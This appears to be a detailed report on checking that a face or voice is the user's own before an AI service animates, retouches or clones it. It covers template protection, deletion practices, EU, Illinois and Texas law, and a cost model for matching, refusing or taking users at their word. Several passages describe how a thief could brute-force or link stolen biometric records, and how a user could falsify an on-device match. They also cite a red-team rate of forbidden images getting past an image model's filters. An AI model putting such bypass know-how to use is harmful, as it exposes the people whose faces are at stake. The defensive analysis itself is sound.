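Services normally protect passwords with a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. They store the hash and compare it with the hash of what the user types next time. This fails for faces because two recordings of Ruth never produce exactly the same numbers, and the slightest change in the numbers gives a completely different hash.

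Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed a way round this in 1999, called fuzzy commitment. It hides a random secret behind the face and uses an error-correcting code to recover it. Suppose the software reduces Ruth's face to nine bits, 101 110 010. Enrolment then takes three steps:

1. The system picks a random secret, 1 0 1, and writes each bit three times to get 111 000 111.
2. It compares this with Ruth's bits, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 010 110 101.
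3. It stores that result and a hash of the secret, then deletes the secret and Ruth's bits.

At a later check, the system combines the new face with the stored string in the same way and takes the majority in each group of three.

| | Ruth, two bits changed | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Bits from the new face | 100 110 011 | 011 100 001 |
| Combined with the stored string | 110 000 110 | 001 010 100 |
| Majority in each group | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
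| Does the hash match? | Yes | No |

If the record leaks, Ruth can renew it by enrolling again with a new secret, say 0 1 1, which changes the stored string to 101 001 101.

This simple version isn't unlinkable, however. A thief who combines the old string with the new one gets 111 111 000, in which the bits within each group are all the same. With two unrelated people, that would happen by chance only 1 time in 64, so the thief can guess that both records are Ruth's. Shuffling the bits into a different order for each service makes this comparison much harder.

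It isn't irreversible either, since a thief could try all eight possible secrets. A real system would use a far longer secret, but the false match rate would still limit the protection. A thief with the stolen record can run the check on his own computer, where nobody limits his attempts. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, he needs about 10,000 strangers' faces on average before one works, which is about as much protection as a four-digit PIN. Once a face works, he has the secret and can calculate Ruth's exact bits.

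Fuzzy commitment also makes matching less accurate. Reducing an embedding to bits loses detail, and the code can correct only a limited number of changes. In the example, two changed bits in the same group would have locked Ruth out. A code that corrects more errors would let her in but also make it easier for other people to pass.

### Comparing faces under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Calculating a similarity score takes only multiplication and addition, so the server can do it without decrypting Ruth's template. In the example, it would produce an encrypted 16, which only the holder of the key could read.

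Encrypting the templates hardly changes accuracy, because the arithmetic is essentially the same, but the templates take up much more space and comparisons take much longer. A provider could probably accept that for Ruth's single comparison, but it would be a heavy burden for YouTube's scan of new uploads.

Deciding who holds the key is harder. If the provider keeps it on the same system as the templates, an intruder can take both. If Ruth's phone holds it, the provider has to trust that the result the phone sends has not been falsified, and the exact score that Hwang and colleagues exploited is exposed on the phone. A separate company could hold the key and return only a yes or no, but Ruth would then have to trust the two companies not to pool what they have.

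### Matching on the user's own device

A simpler design keeps the template on Ruth's phone and does the comparison there, as phones already do when they unlock. The provider receives only the result, so a breach of its servers exposes no templates. If the phone can run a good matcher, the comparison can be as fast as on a server and nearly as accurate. Ruth has to enrol again when she changes phones, and she can't use the check from a borrowed laptop.

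But face unlock protects the phone's owner from everybody else, while the portrait check has to protect Ruth from Dan, who may be running it on his own phone. Hwang and colleagues point out that someone who controls the device can inspect the comparison while it runs. Dan might also alter the software so that it always reports a match.

The provider could accept only answers signed by a secure chip in the phone, with each signature covering the exact portrait the phone compared. That would stop Dan from passing with his own picture and then sending Ruth's. It would also exclude people with older phones and make the provider depend on the chip maker for its security. On-device matching greatly reduces what a breach can expose, but makes it harder for the provider to trust the result.

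### What services promise to delete

Services differ in what they keep as well as in how long they keep it.

| Service | What it stores | When it deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube likeness detection | Selfie video, legal name and template | Up to three years after the user last signed in, or when they turn the feature off |
| YouTube avatars | Selfie and voice recordings | After three years without new content from the avatar, or on request |
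| Meta's account recovery | Video selfie | Deletes the embeddings immediately after the comparison, but stores the video |
| Discord's test with Persona | Information that users submitted | Within seven days |

YouTube keeps a likeness-detection template for up to three years after the user last signs in, so the template of someone who signs in every week to watch a video could last as long as the account. For an avatar, the three years run from the last time its owner made something new with it. Under YouTube's terms, a person who tried an avatar once and then only watched other people's videos would lose it after three years.

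Turning off likeness detection deletes the selfie video, the name and the template. Information from the identity document stays in the user's Google payments profile until they delete it there. Users who agree to let YouTube improve its detection models with their templates can withdraw that consent separately. When someone deletes a Gemini avatar, Google deletes the face and voice recordings but not the videos they have already made with it.

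Meta comes closest to deleting data immediately. People locked out of Facebook or Instagram can record a video selfie, which software compares with their profile pictures. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* states that the company deletes the embeddings as soon as the comparison ends, whether or not it finds a match. It keeps the selfie longer. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) said the company would encrypt and store the video, and Meta may later compute new embeddings from it to check that the technology works. Tinder instead keeps the template but not the video.

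Meta's choice exposes more than Tinder's if an intruder can read the stored files, because a video shows the person directly and anyone can compute a template from it. Tinder's choice makes it easier to search for the same face again. A promise to delete "facial recognition data" may cover only the video or only the template, so users need to know which.

In a test, the chat service Discord could keep submissions from a small number of users for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). Delaying deletion like this gives a user who fails the check time to appeal without recording everything again.

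### A standing template or a new selfie each time

Ruth's provider could keep her template for future requests or ask her for a new selfie each time and delete it after the comparison. The number of checks it holds at any moment is roughly

checks per day × days it keeps each one

Suppose a million users each make four checks a year, which is about 11,000 checks a day.

| How long the provider keeps the face data | What it holds at any moment |
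|---|---|
| One hour | Data from about 460 checks |
| Seven days | Data from about 77,000 checks |
| Until the user leaves | Templates of 1 million users |

Quick deletion protects well against a brief break-in but poorly against a long one. A thief who copies the database once would get about 2,000 times as many records from the third provider as from the first. An intruder who stays for a year and copies each selfie as it arrives would get nearly everyone's from all three. The sellers of the IDScan data claimed to have had that kind of access.

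New selfies also take up users' time. At the 4.8% rate of wrongful rejection that DHS measured for Idemia's liveness check, four million checks a year would produce 192,000 failed first attempts, four times as many as a million enrolments would. A passive check that wrongly rejects fewer than 0.5% would produce under 20,000. The argument for keeping templates therefore weakens as liveness checks make fewer wrongful rejections.

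For a single birthday video, a one-time comparison suits Ruth better. It confirms that the person at the camera is the person in the portrait, and she may never need the template again. It also leaves Dan no stored reference to corrupt, so he would have to fool the liveness check again for every video.

If she makes a video of herself every week, a standing enrolment is more reasonable. With an avatar, the provider has to keep her recording anyway to generate the videos, so deleting the template would protect her very little. She would benefit more from an expiry date set by when she last used the avatar, and from a delete button that covers the recording, the template and any copy of her licence.

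Even after a one-time check, the provider needs some record in case Ruth later complains that someone has animated her picture. It could log the account, the time, the result and a hash of the portrait, and leave out the selfie, the template and the score. If she sent in the original file, the provider could hash it and find the account that had submitted it. A hash changes completely if someone crops or resaves the picture, so the provider couldn't match altered copies this way. It could match more of them if it kept the portrait itself, but it would then have another picture of her face to protect.

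## How the law treats a check of one's own face or voice

Before Ruth's provider decides what to delete, it needs a legal basis for comparing her face with the portrait. In the EU it will usually need her explicit consent, and in Illinois a written release. Both are easy enough to get from Ruth when the portrait is hers. Dan's upload is harder, because the provider can find out that the face is someone else's only by scanning it.

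### When a photo becomes biometric data in the EU

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, Ruth's portrait is personal data as soon as she uploads it, but it isn't yet biometric data. According to Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, the law's definition covers only data that come from "specific technical processing" of someone's characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. PANELFIT, a European project that wrote data protection guidelines for researchers, quotes Recital 51 of the law's preamble, under which photographs count as biometric data only when a technical process makes it possible to identify or authenticate the person. In a self-check, that happens when the neural network computes the embedding. A moderator who compares two pictures by eye probably doesn't create biometric data.

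Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception applies. A provider should assume that this covers one-to-one checks, because the definition of biometric data includes data that "confirm" an identification, and because the EU is now considering a special exception for verification, which it would hardly need if the prohibition didn't apply. A provider might still argue that a one-to-one check identifies nobody, since the user has already said who they are.

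Software that animates Ruth's portrait also analyses her face, but to draw her, not to recognise her, so Article 9 probably doesn't apply. A provider that accepts her word that the face is hers may therefore have fewer legal duties than one that checks.

The UK kept the same definition when it left the EU. *Key data protection concepts*, guidance from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, adds that information about dead people isn't personal data. So if Ruth wants to animate a photo of her late grandfather, British data protection law doesn't stop the provider from comparing his face with other pictures of him.

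### Whether Ruth's consent is free

Explicit consent is one of the exceptions to the prohibition, according to the recital reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. The provider has to tell Ruth that it will compute templates from her selfie and her portrait, and explain why and for how long it will keep them. She has to agree in an express statement, separately from the general terms of service. Saying "this is me" isn't enough, because she would be claiming an identity without agreeing to anything. She must also be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it.

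The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given, which is a problem if the provider makes videos only for people who accept the face match. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its 2020 guidelines on video devices that a company relying on consent for biometric authentication must offer an alternative without biometrics, and without extra costs or restrictions.

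The provider can reasonably reply that nobody needs a birthday video, that Ruth can get one elsewhere, and that the comparison protects people like her from people like Dan. That argument is much stronger for a video tool than for a bank or an employer. But the EDPB's guidelines make no exception for unimportant services, so a cautious provider would offer an alternative to the face match. If the alternative is just ticking a box, Dan will choose it. A better one is for a member of staff to compare the portrait with a short video of Ruth giving her consent. This costs more than software, but only users who decline the face match would need it.

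### The proposed exception for verification

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would let companies verify people's identity from biometric data without asking for consent, as long as the data or the means needed for the verification stay under the person's sole control.

Whether a design would qualify depends on what "sole control" means. A June draft by the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, defines the term (Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)). The person must be able to decide when and how a company uses their biometric data. The company must not be technically able to read the data in decrypted form or use it for anything beyond the comparison. The table applies this test to the designs Ruth's provider might choose.

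| Design | Under Ruth's sole control? |
|---|---|
| Ruth's phone stores the template and makes the comparison | Yes |
| The provider stores the template, but only Ruth has the key | Yes, if the provider can't use the data for anything else |
| The provider stores both the template and the key | No |
| Ruth sends a new selfie each time, and the provider deletes it after the comparison | Probably not, because the provider can see the selfie |

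The last design leaves nothing behind for a thief, but it would probably still need Ruth's consent. The draft favours control over quick deletion.

Companies would also have to show that the check is necessary and, if two methods are equally effective, choose the less intrusive one. A self-check has a fairly good chance of passing this test, since a password can't show who is in a portrait. The June draft also suggests making sure that nobody can reconstruct the original face or voice sample from the template, a safeguard that wasn't in the Council's May version. Ordinary templates probably wouldn't meet that standard, given how well researchers have rebuilt faces from them.

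The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the exception provided the verification mechanism stays under the individual's sole control, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. They also wanted the text to clarify that companies should use less intrusive methods where reasonable, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, was more suspicious, describing the proposal as letting companies use biometric data when they "say" the information stays under the person's control. The Council's definition partly answers this objection because it depends on what the company can technically do, though users would still need an auditor or a regulator to confirm what that is.

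None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with added safeguards for biometric verification, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Until the law changes, a provider in the EU will normally need explicit consent.

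### What the AI Act leaves out of its high-risk category

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 3 defines biometric verification as automated one-to-one verification of people's identity by comparing their biometric data with data they provided earlier. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be. Ruth's self-check fits that exclusion well.

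The words "sole purpose" limit it, though. If the provider also searches all its users' faces for duplicate accounts, the system does more than confirm Ruth's claim. Even that search may not count as remote identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. YouTube's scan of new uploads is closer to that definition, because the people in the videos take no active part.

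A system can also become high-risk if it adds other kinds of analysis. Recital 14 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 14 Biometric data*) lists categorising people and recognising their emotions as further uses of biometric data, and Annex III treats emotion recognition as high-risk. Synthesia's moderators may turn away someone who seems coerced or confused. If the company used software to judge this from the person's face or voice, that software might count as an emotion recognition system.

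Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The EU has postponed these duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The AI Act's exclusion for verification doesn't affect the GDPR, so a check that isn't high-risk can still be unlawful without consent.

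### Where Google doesn't offer avatars

In June 2026 Google listed Gemini avatars as unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, without giving a reason.

The list of excluded countries doesn't show that any one EU statute is the reason. The AI Act isn't law in Switzerland or the UK, which are both on the list. All the excluded countries have the GDPR or a similar privacy law, so privacy law may be the reason, but this doesn't prove it. Google also supported avatars only in English at the time, but language alone can't explain why the UK was excluded.

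### Written releases and damages in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. It exempts photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face templates that companies computed from photographs.

Before Ruth's provider scans her face, it must tell her in writing that it is collecting or storing her biometric data, why, and for how long, and she must sign a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of her last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A provider that needed her face only for a single birthday video therefore can't wait three years to destroy the data.

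Ruth can sue if the provider breaks these rules, even if she has suffered no other harm. The Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company commits a new violation with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers.

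The state legislature changed this in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that person can now recover damages only once. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature is enough for a release, so a provider can get Ruth's release on her phone. Suppose a service never asked for a release and has 40,000 users in Illinois who each make four checks a year. The table shows the statutory damages for the first year.

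| Rule | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| One violation per scan | $160 million | $800 million |
| One violation per person | $40 million | $200 million |

The amendment removes most of the extra cost of checking often, though a service that collects both faces and voices may still have to pay each person twice. Even the lower amounts are very large for a feature that makes birthday videos, and a written release would have avoided them.

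Keeping the comparison on the user's phone also helps legally. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim over Face ID and Touch ID because Apple didn't possess or collect the data, which users stored on their own devices and could delete. This reasoning is close to the EU's idea of sole control, which also favours comparison on the device.

### Texas and its large settlements

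Texas requires a company to notify someone and get their consent before capturing their face geometry or voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but the consent doesn't have to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

| | EU (GDPR) | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before the check | Explicit consent or another exception | Written notice and release | Notice and consent |
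| Latest date for deletion | When the purpose no longer requires the data | When the purpose ends, or three years after the last interaction if sooner | One year after the purpose ends |
| Who can act | Regulators and individuals | Individuals | Attorney general |
| Financial penalty | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus compensation | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, or actual losses if higher | Up to $25,000 per violation |

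Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's use of face recognition on photos that people had uploaded. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle biometric claims, along with claims about location tracking and private browsing. Neither case concerned a check that a user had asked for. In the Meta case, Texas objected that Facebook had scanned the faces of everyone in users' pictures, including people who had never used Facebook.

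### When the face belongs to someone else

If Dan uploads Ruth's portrait from his own account, the provider has consent to use Dan's face but not Ruth's. It has to compute an embedding of her face to discover that the portrait doesn't show him. The check is meant to protect people like Ruth, but in the earlier example of a million requests, even a perfect matcher would process up to 50,000 faces without the person's consent.

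The GDPR has no obvious exception for this. It exempts data that someone has "manifestly made public", but Ruth's employer posted the portrait, and publishing a photo isn't the same as publishing a template. The proposed exception for verification doesn't clearly help either, because the Council's draft describes verification as a comparison of data provided by the person "who is thereby claiming his or her identity". Ruth has neither provided the picture nor claimed anything.

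The EDPB's guidelines give the example of a hotel that scans arriving guests to spot VIPs, who have all agreed to face recognition. The EDPB considers this unlawful unless every other guest has agreed too, since the system has to scan them all to find the VIPs. On a strict reading, a self-check has the same problem whenever someone uploads another person's picture.

YouTube's likeness detection resembles the hotel even more closely. The "legitimate interests" YouTube cites for scanning people who haven't enrolled can justify ordinary processing under Article 6 of the GDPR, but they aren't among the exceptions in Article 9. YouTube therefore has to argue that it doesn't process these faces to identify anyone, and the hotel example counts against that argument. YouTube says the feature is unavailable in some countries.

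*Zellmer v. Meta* is the leading case in Illinois on people who never signed up. Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook scanned them to suggest whom to tag. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers. In June 2024 a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning and held that the Act protects non-users too. Meta still won, because the court accepted that the "face signatures" Facebook had computed couldn't identify people who weren't on Facebook.

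A self-check could use the same defence if the provider discarded Ruth's embedding straight away and had nothing else to compare it with. The defence would be weaker if Ruth were also enrolled, since the provider would then hold a template that could identify her. It may also weaken as technology improves, because the court relied on evidence that nobody could turn a face signature back into a face. A future claimant could point out that researchers have rebuilt faces from ordinary templates, although those tests didn't use Meta's signatures.

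In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, to people whose faces the company had collected. Clearview kept the faces and sold searches of them, which is far more intrusive than a failed self-check. *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in Illinois in December 2025, is a closer comparison. A woman who joined an online meeting alleges that the company's note-taking software made a voiceprint of her, although she had never opened an account or signed a release. A voice-cloning service would face a similar claim if it computed a voiceprint from a clip of somebody who wasn't its customer.

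Since January 2026, an amended Texas statute has barred companies from treating a picture's presence on the internet as consent to scan the face in it, unless the person in the picture made it public. The employer's copy of Ruth's portrait isn't enough to show that she consented. But the amendment also exempts AI systems that companies use to prevent identity theft or fraud, and a provider could argue that stopping Dan falls under this exemption.

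A provider can scan fewer strangers even where the law remains unclear. It can check only one face in a group photo, and it can complete the login and liveness check before scanning the portrait, so that it doesn't scan a victim's face when an impostor fails those steps. A service that makes avatars only from live recordings largely avoids scanning strangers.

### Laws that push providers towards checking

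Other laws create liability for making or sharing somebody's likeness without permission. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people rights in their voice and likeness. It also applies to companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. A cloning service that lets anyone copy a voice by ticking a box is more exposed than a general assistant, which has many other purposes. A consent phrase would help the service show that it clones voices with the speaker's permission.

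Since January 2025, Illinois has also let people sue over unauthorised digital replicas if the defendant knew the replica was unauthorised. This gives a provider a reason to find out whose face it is animating, but BIPA makes it risky to do so by scanning the face.

The EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. A face match could support a user's claim that an image shows only themselves. But most general assistants can comply more simply, and without biometric data, by refusing to make sexual images of any real person.

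The US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must include the signature of the victim or someone authorised to act for them, contact details, and a statement that the victim didn't consent. The Act doesn't require an identity document or a face match. Asking for either could discourage victims and use up much of the 48 hours, but without such a check a stranger could sign as the person pictured and have a lawful image removed.

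Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company that has reasonable doubts about who is asking to see or delete personal data may request more information to confirm their identity. If Ruth asks a provider to delete every video of her, it may need to check that the request isn't from someone else trying to destroy her work.

YouTube has gone further than these laws require for people who use its likeness detection. When they request the removal of a video, YouTube fills in the form with the legal name from their identity check, and its reviewers may see a still from their enrolment selfie to help find the right person. A member of the channel's team can file the request for them without further verification. YouTube can still reject the request, for example because the video is parody or satire.

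## Choosing between matching, refusing and taking the user's word

A face check involves consent forms, stored records and a risk of scanning strangers, so a provider has good reason to see how much it can do without one.

### What a provider can do without comparing faces

The cheapest method is an attestation, which means taking the user's word. In March 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for Sora that combined an attestation with limits on output, which were stricter for uploaded photos of people than for recorded characters. OpenAI also watermarked every video made from such a photo when the user shared it.

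The idea is to accept weak evidence but allow only low-risk uses. If Dan ticks the box and uploads Ruth's portrait, he gets a video of her, but he shouldn't get one that degrades her. OpenAI described the limits on photos only in general terms. Its optional settings for characters restricted major changes to a person's appearance and embarrassing situations, which suggests what such limits can cover. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* noted that the company published no external evaluation. The app closed a month later, so there is little evidence of how well the rule worked.

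OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes software that checks the user's prompt, any uploaded picture, the two together, and the generated image. It describes no check of who is in the picture. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 1.09% of the prompts got a forbidden image past the filters with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other.

These rates are low for deliberate attacks, but the test counts only images that break the rules no matter who asks for them. A cheerful picture of Ruth at a rival company's party would pass every filter, yet she could lose a promotion if Dan made it and sent it to her manager.

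Strict limits also frustrate honest users. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users complained, about a week after Sora's launch, that violation errors blocked almost everything they tried, although those limits mainly concerned copyright.

Labels and watermarks work after the provider has made the video. A visible label warns viewers that the video is synthetic, and an invisible watermark lets software detect this even if someone crops the label out. Since August 2026 the EU has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Many Sora videos also showed their creator's name in a moving watermark, which would have helped Ruth find out who had used her picture. Labels help most against deception,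 such as a fake video in which Ruth asks her mother for money, and much less against humiliation, because people can enjoy a cruel video that they know is fake.

A camera can also sign a photo as it takes it, so that software can later check which device took the picture and whether anyone has changed it. If Ruth takes a selfie inside the app, a signed record shows that she didn't copy the file from a website. But Dan could photograph a printout of her portrait and get a valid signature. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes a related proof that an authorised model made a file under a stated policy, without revealing the prompt. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for large generative models, and they provide no evidence about who is in the picture.

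The best non-biometric evidence of permission is approval given through the depicted person's own user account. Suppose Dan says that a portrait shows Ruth and that he wants a video for her leaving party. The provider can send Ruth the portrait and script and ask her to approve them. Her approval covers the purpose of the video, which a face match can't do. But the provider has to know which account is hers, or Dan could open a second account in her name and approve his own request. If Ruth's employer supplies the assistant and its staff directory already holds the same portrait under her name, the system can match the two image files without comparing faces. Without such a directory, someone usually has to link her face to her account through enrolment.

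A shared registry could record people's permissions for many services at once. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that identifies the people and works named in a prompt, looks up their conditions, and allows the request only if it meets those conditions. It treats anyone missing from the registry as having refused. In the paper's example, the singer Grimes lets people use her voice with their own songs but not with somebody else's, so a request for her to sing "Rolling in the Deep" fails.

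A similar scheme, the Human Consent Standard, launched in May 2026. It lets people mark the use of their likeness as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Permissions In Entertainment* (2026) points out that the standard is voluntary, so a service acting in bad faith can choose not to check what people have chosen.

A registry lookup needs a name, and a user who says "this is me" doesn't give one. Hutiri and colleagues treat a user's own photo as new material for which consent is implicit. If Dan passed off Ruth's portrait as a photo of himself, their system would have no name to look up and could catch him only by recognising her face.

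### The expected cost of each answer

One way to choose is to estimate the average cost of each answer per request. Let p be the chance that the claim is false, H the harm of a wrongful yes, and V what an honest user loses if the provider turns them away. For a check, let m be the share of false claims it misses, r the share of honest users it rejects, and K the cost of running it on one person, including their time and the privacy risk. Then:

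- Taking the user's word costs p × H.
- Refusing costs (1 − p) × V.
- Matching costs p × m × H + (1 − p) × r × V + K.

This example uses invented figures for Ruth's speaking video. 1% of claims are false, and accepting one does $500 of harm on average, because most impostors are playing pranks but a few commit fraud. An honest user values the video at $10. The check misses 5% of impostors, rejects 5% of honest users and costs $1 per person. Output limits would prevent 60% of the harm but cost each honest user $1 in lost features. The table shows the cost per request, with the cheapest answer in the last column.

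| Assumption | Take their word | Word plus output limits | Match | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $5.00 | $2.99 | $1.75 | $9.90 | Match |
| Only 0.1% of claims are false | $0.50 | $1.20 | $1.52 | $9.99 | Take their word |
| The check costs $5 per person | $5.00 | $2.99 | $5.75 | $9.90 | Word plus output limits |
| The check misses 80% of impostors | $5.00 | $2.99 | $5.50 | $9.90 | Word plus output limits |
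| A wrongful yes does $20,000 of harm | $200.00 | $80.99 | $11.50 | $9.90 | Refuse |

With the other figures unchanged, matching becomes cheaper than taking the user's word when more than about 1 claim in 320 is false. The share of false claims is the hardest figure to find out, because a successful liar looks like an honest user in the provider's records. A provider could ask a random sample of users for a selfie, but liars would be more likely to decline.

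The harm of wrongly agreeing to Dan's request also depends on what he could do elsewhere. Nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible on the day its ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. If Dan would use one of those instead, a general assistant's refusal prevents little harm.

A provider shouldn't assume that its tool adds almost no harm just because worse tools exist, since a convenient tool can cause harm that obscure ones don't. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people. They generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Undressing software had existed for years, but Grok let a very large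 audience do the same thing by typing a few words.

Adding up the inconvenience and harm also obscures who bears them. Checks and refusals inconvenience honest users, while the harm falls on people like Ruth, who may never have used the service. Someone might reasonably object to weighing many people's convenience against one person's reputation. A provider that agrees can give the harm more weight. As that weight increases, the comparison favours matching first and then refusal.

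### Five requests

The next table applies the same method to five requests, again with invented figures. The check costs $1. It accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 5% of honest users, except for voices, where it accepts 30% of impostors and rejects 10% of honest users. The figures for retouching assume that the provider already blocks sexual and degrading edits.

| Request | False claims | Harm of a wrongful yes | Loss to an honest user refused | Take their word | Match | Refuse |
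|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my photo | 1% | $1 | $2 | $0.01 | $1.10 | $1.98 |
| Retouch my portrait | 1% | $20 | $3 | $0.20 | $1.16 | $2.97 |
| Make a video of me speaking | 1% | $500 | $10 | $5.00 | $1.75 | $9.90 |
| Clone my voice | 1% | $5,000 | $50 | $50.00 | $20.95 | $49.50 |
| Remove a fake of me | 30% | $50 | $1,000 | $15.00 | $36.75 | $700.00 |

When a user asks for a description of a photo and says it shows them, the assistant should take their word. It can describe hair, clothes and expression in anybody's photo, so a user gains nothing by lying. Saying "this is me" shouldn't get the assistant to do anything riskier. OpenAI's *Service terms* forbid using its image features to help identify a person or to infer private or sensitive information about them. A critic would say that this is too strict for a user who may want to ask about a mole on her own cheek, but she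 can crop the picture to show only the mole.

When a user asks to have their portrait retouched, the provider should again take the user's word, but with firm limits on the output. Fixing red eyes or a creased collar can't do much harm. Other edits can do serious harm. The Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reported that Grok accepted uploads of real people and produced thousands of sexualised images of women and minors before its developer, xAI, restricted editing in January 2026. An identity check was the wrong remedy for the worst of those images, because a sexualised picture of a child is unacceptable whoever asks for it.

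EU law now limits how far a system can rely on the user's word. Under the amended AI Act, an intimate image of an identifiable person requires that person's explicit consent, so a user can't consent for someone else by ticking a box (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The ban on non-consensual intimate images also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

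The critic has a stronger case on edits that are harmless only when the person pictured asks for them. Ruth might add a bruise to her own face for a Halloween invitation, but Dan might add one to Ruth's face to suggest that her husband hits her. The provider could limit checks to edits that go well beyond ordinary retouching.

**Make a video of me speaking.** Matching or an avatar that the user has recorded live works best here. A filter can't easily protect Ruth, because the most damaging video may contain ordinary words, such as "I've decided to resign". Some products also accept photos. Google, for example, tells Gemini users that they can use an avatar or continue uploading their own photos. If both routes lead to the same video, Dan will avoid the check by uploading a photo. The provider should therefore offer less for an unverified photo, perhaps a short silent animation or a preset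 greeting with a visible label.

When a user asks for a clone of their own voice, matching is the best choice on these figures, preferably with a newly issued phrase that the user reads aloud. The harm is greater than for a single video because a clone can be used to say any number of things later, and somebody who hears it on the phone sees no label. On these assumptions, even an unreliable check is better than refusing or taking the user's word, as long as it prevents more than about 13% of the harm that impostors would do.

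A critic would reply that the impostors who get through aren't typical, because the professional fraudsters who do most of the damage are also the most likely to forge the phrase. If the fraudsters who pass account for 90% of the harm, matching costs $50.95 and refusing is slightly cheaper. The provider can reduce the harm by watermarking the clone's audio, limiting what the clone may say, and keeping it inside the provider's own product instead of letting users download it. Google has been similarly cautious. It lets users build an avatar with their own voice but is holding back on audio editing, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*.

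When someone asks a provider to remove a fake of them, the provider should usually take their word first and check later. Removing a lawful video by mistake hides it until its owner appeals, but refusing a real victim leaves the fake online. Taking the complainant's word therefore does the least harm, even if 30% of complaints are false. The avatar company HeyGen lets the person shown in a video request its removal at any time, according to *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on the company's video model.

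People could falsely report real footage as fake to get it taken down. Suppose a councillor is filmed taking a bribe and complains that the video is fake. A face match wouldn't help, because it would show that the face is his but not whether the video is genuine. The site could look for watermarks and signed records, though a missing watermark doesn't prove that a video is real. It should keep footage of public interest online while a person reviews the complaint.

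Finding unknown fakes is a different task from removing one the victim has already found. TikTok's new likeness detection, which searches AI-generated videos for an enrolled person's face, needs an identity check for the same reason as YouTube's. A general assistant usually can't take down a video on another company's site, but it doesn't need proof of identity to help Ruth find the right form and write the complaint.

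### Who loses under each answer

Matching shuts out people who can't or won't enrol. Some have a disability that makes the recording difficult or lack a suitable phone, and others don't want to give a company a recording of their face. Providers may also exclude people by age or location, as Google does by limiting the personal avatars in its video editor to adults in certain regions. A provider can offer these people a review by staff, or the more limited video it allows for unverified photos. Neither is as quick or as good as automatic approval, so some unfairness remains. Letting them make anything on their word alone would be fairer to them, but Dan would then avoid the check by claiming that he couldn't enrol either.

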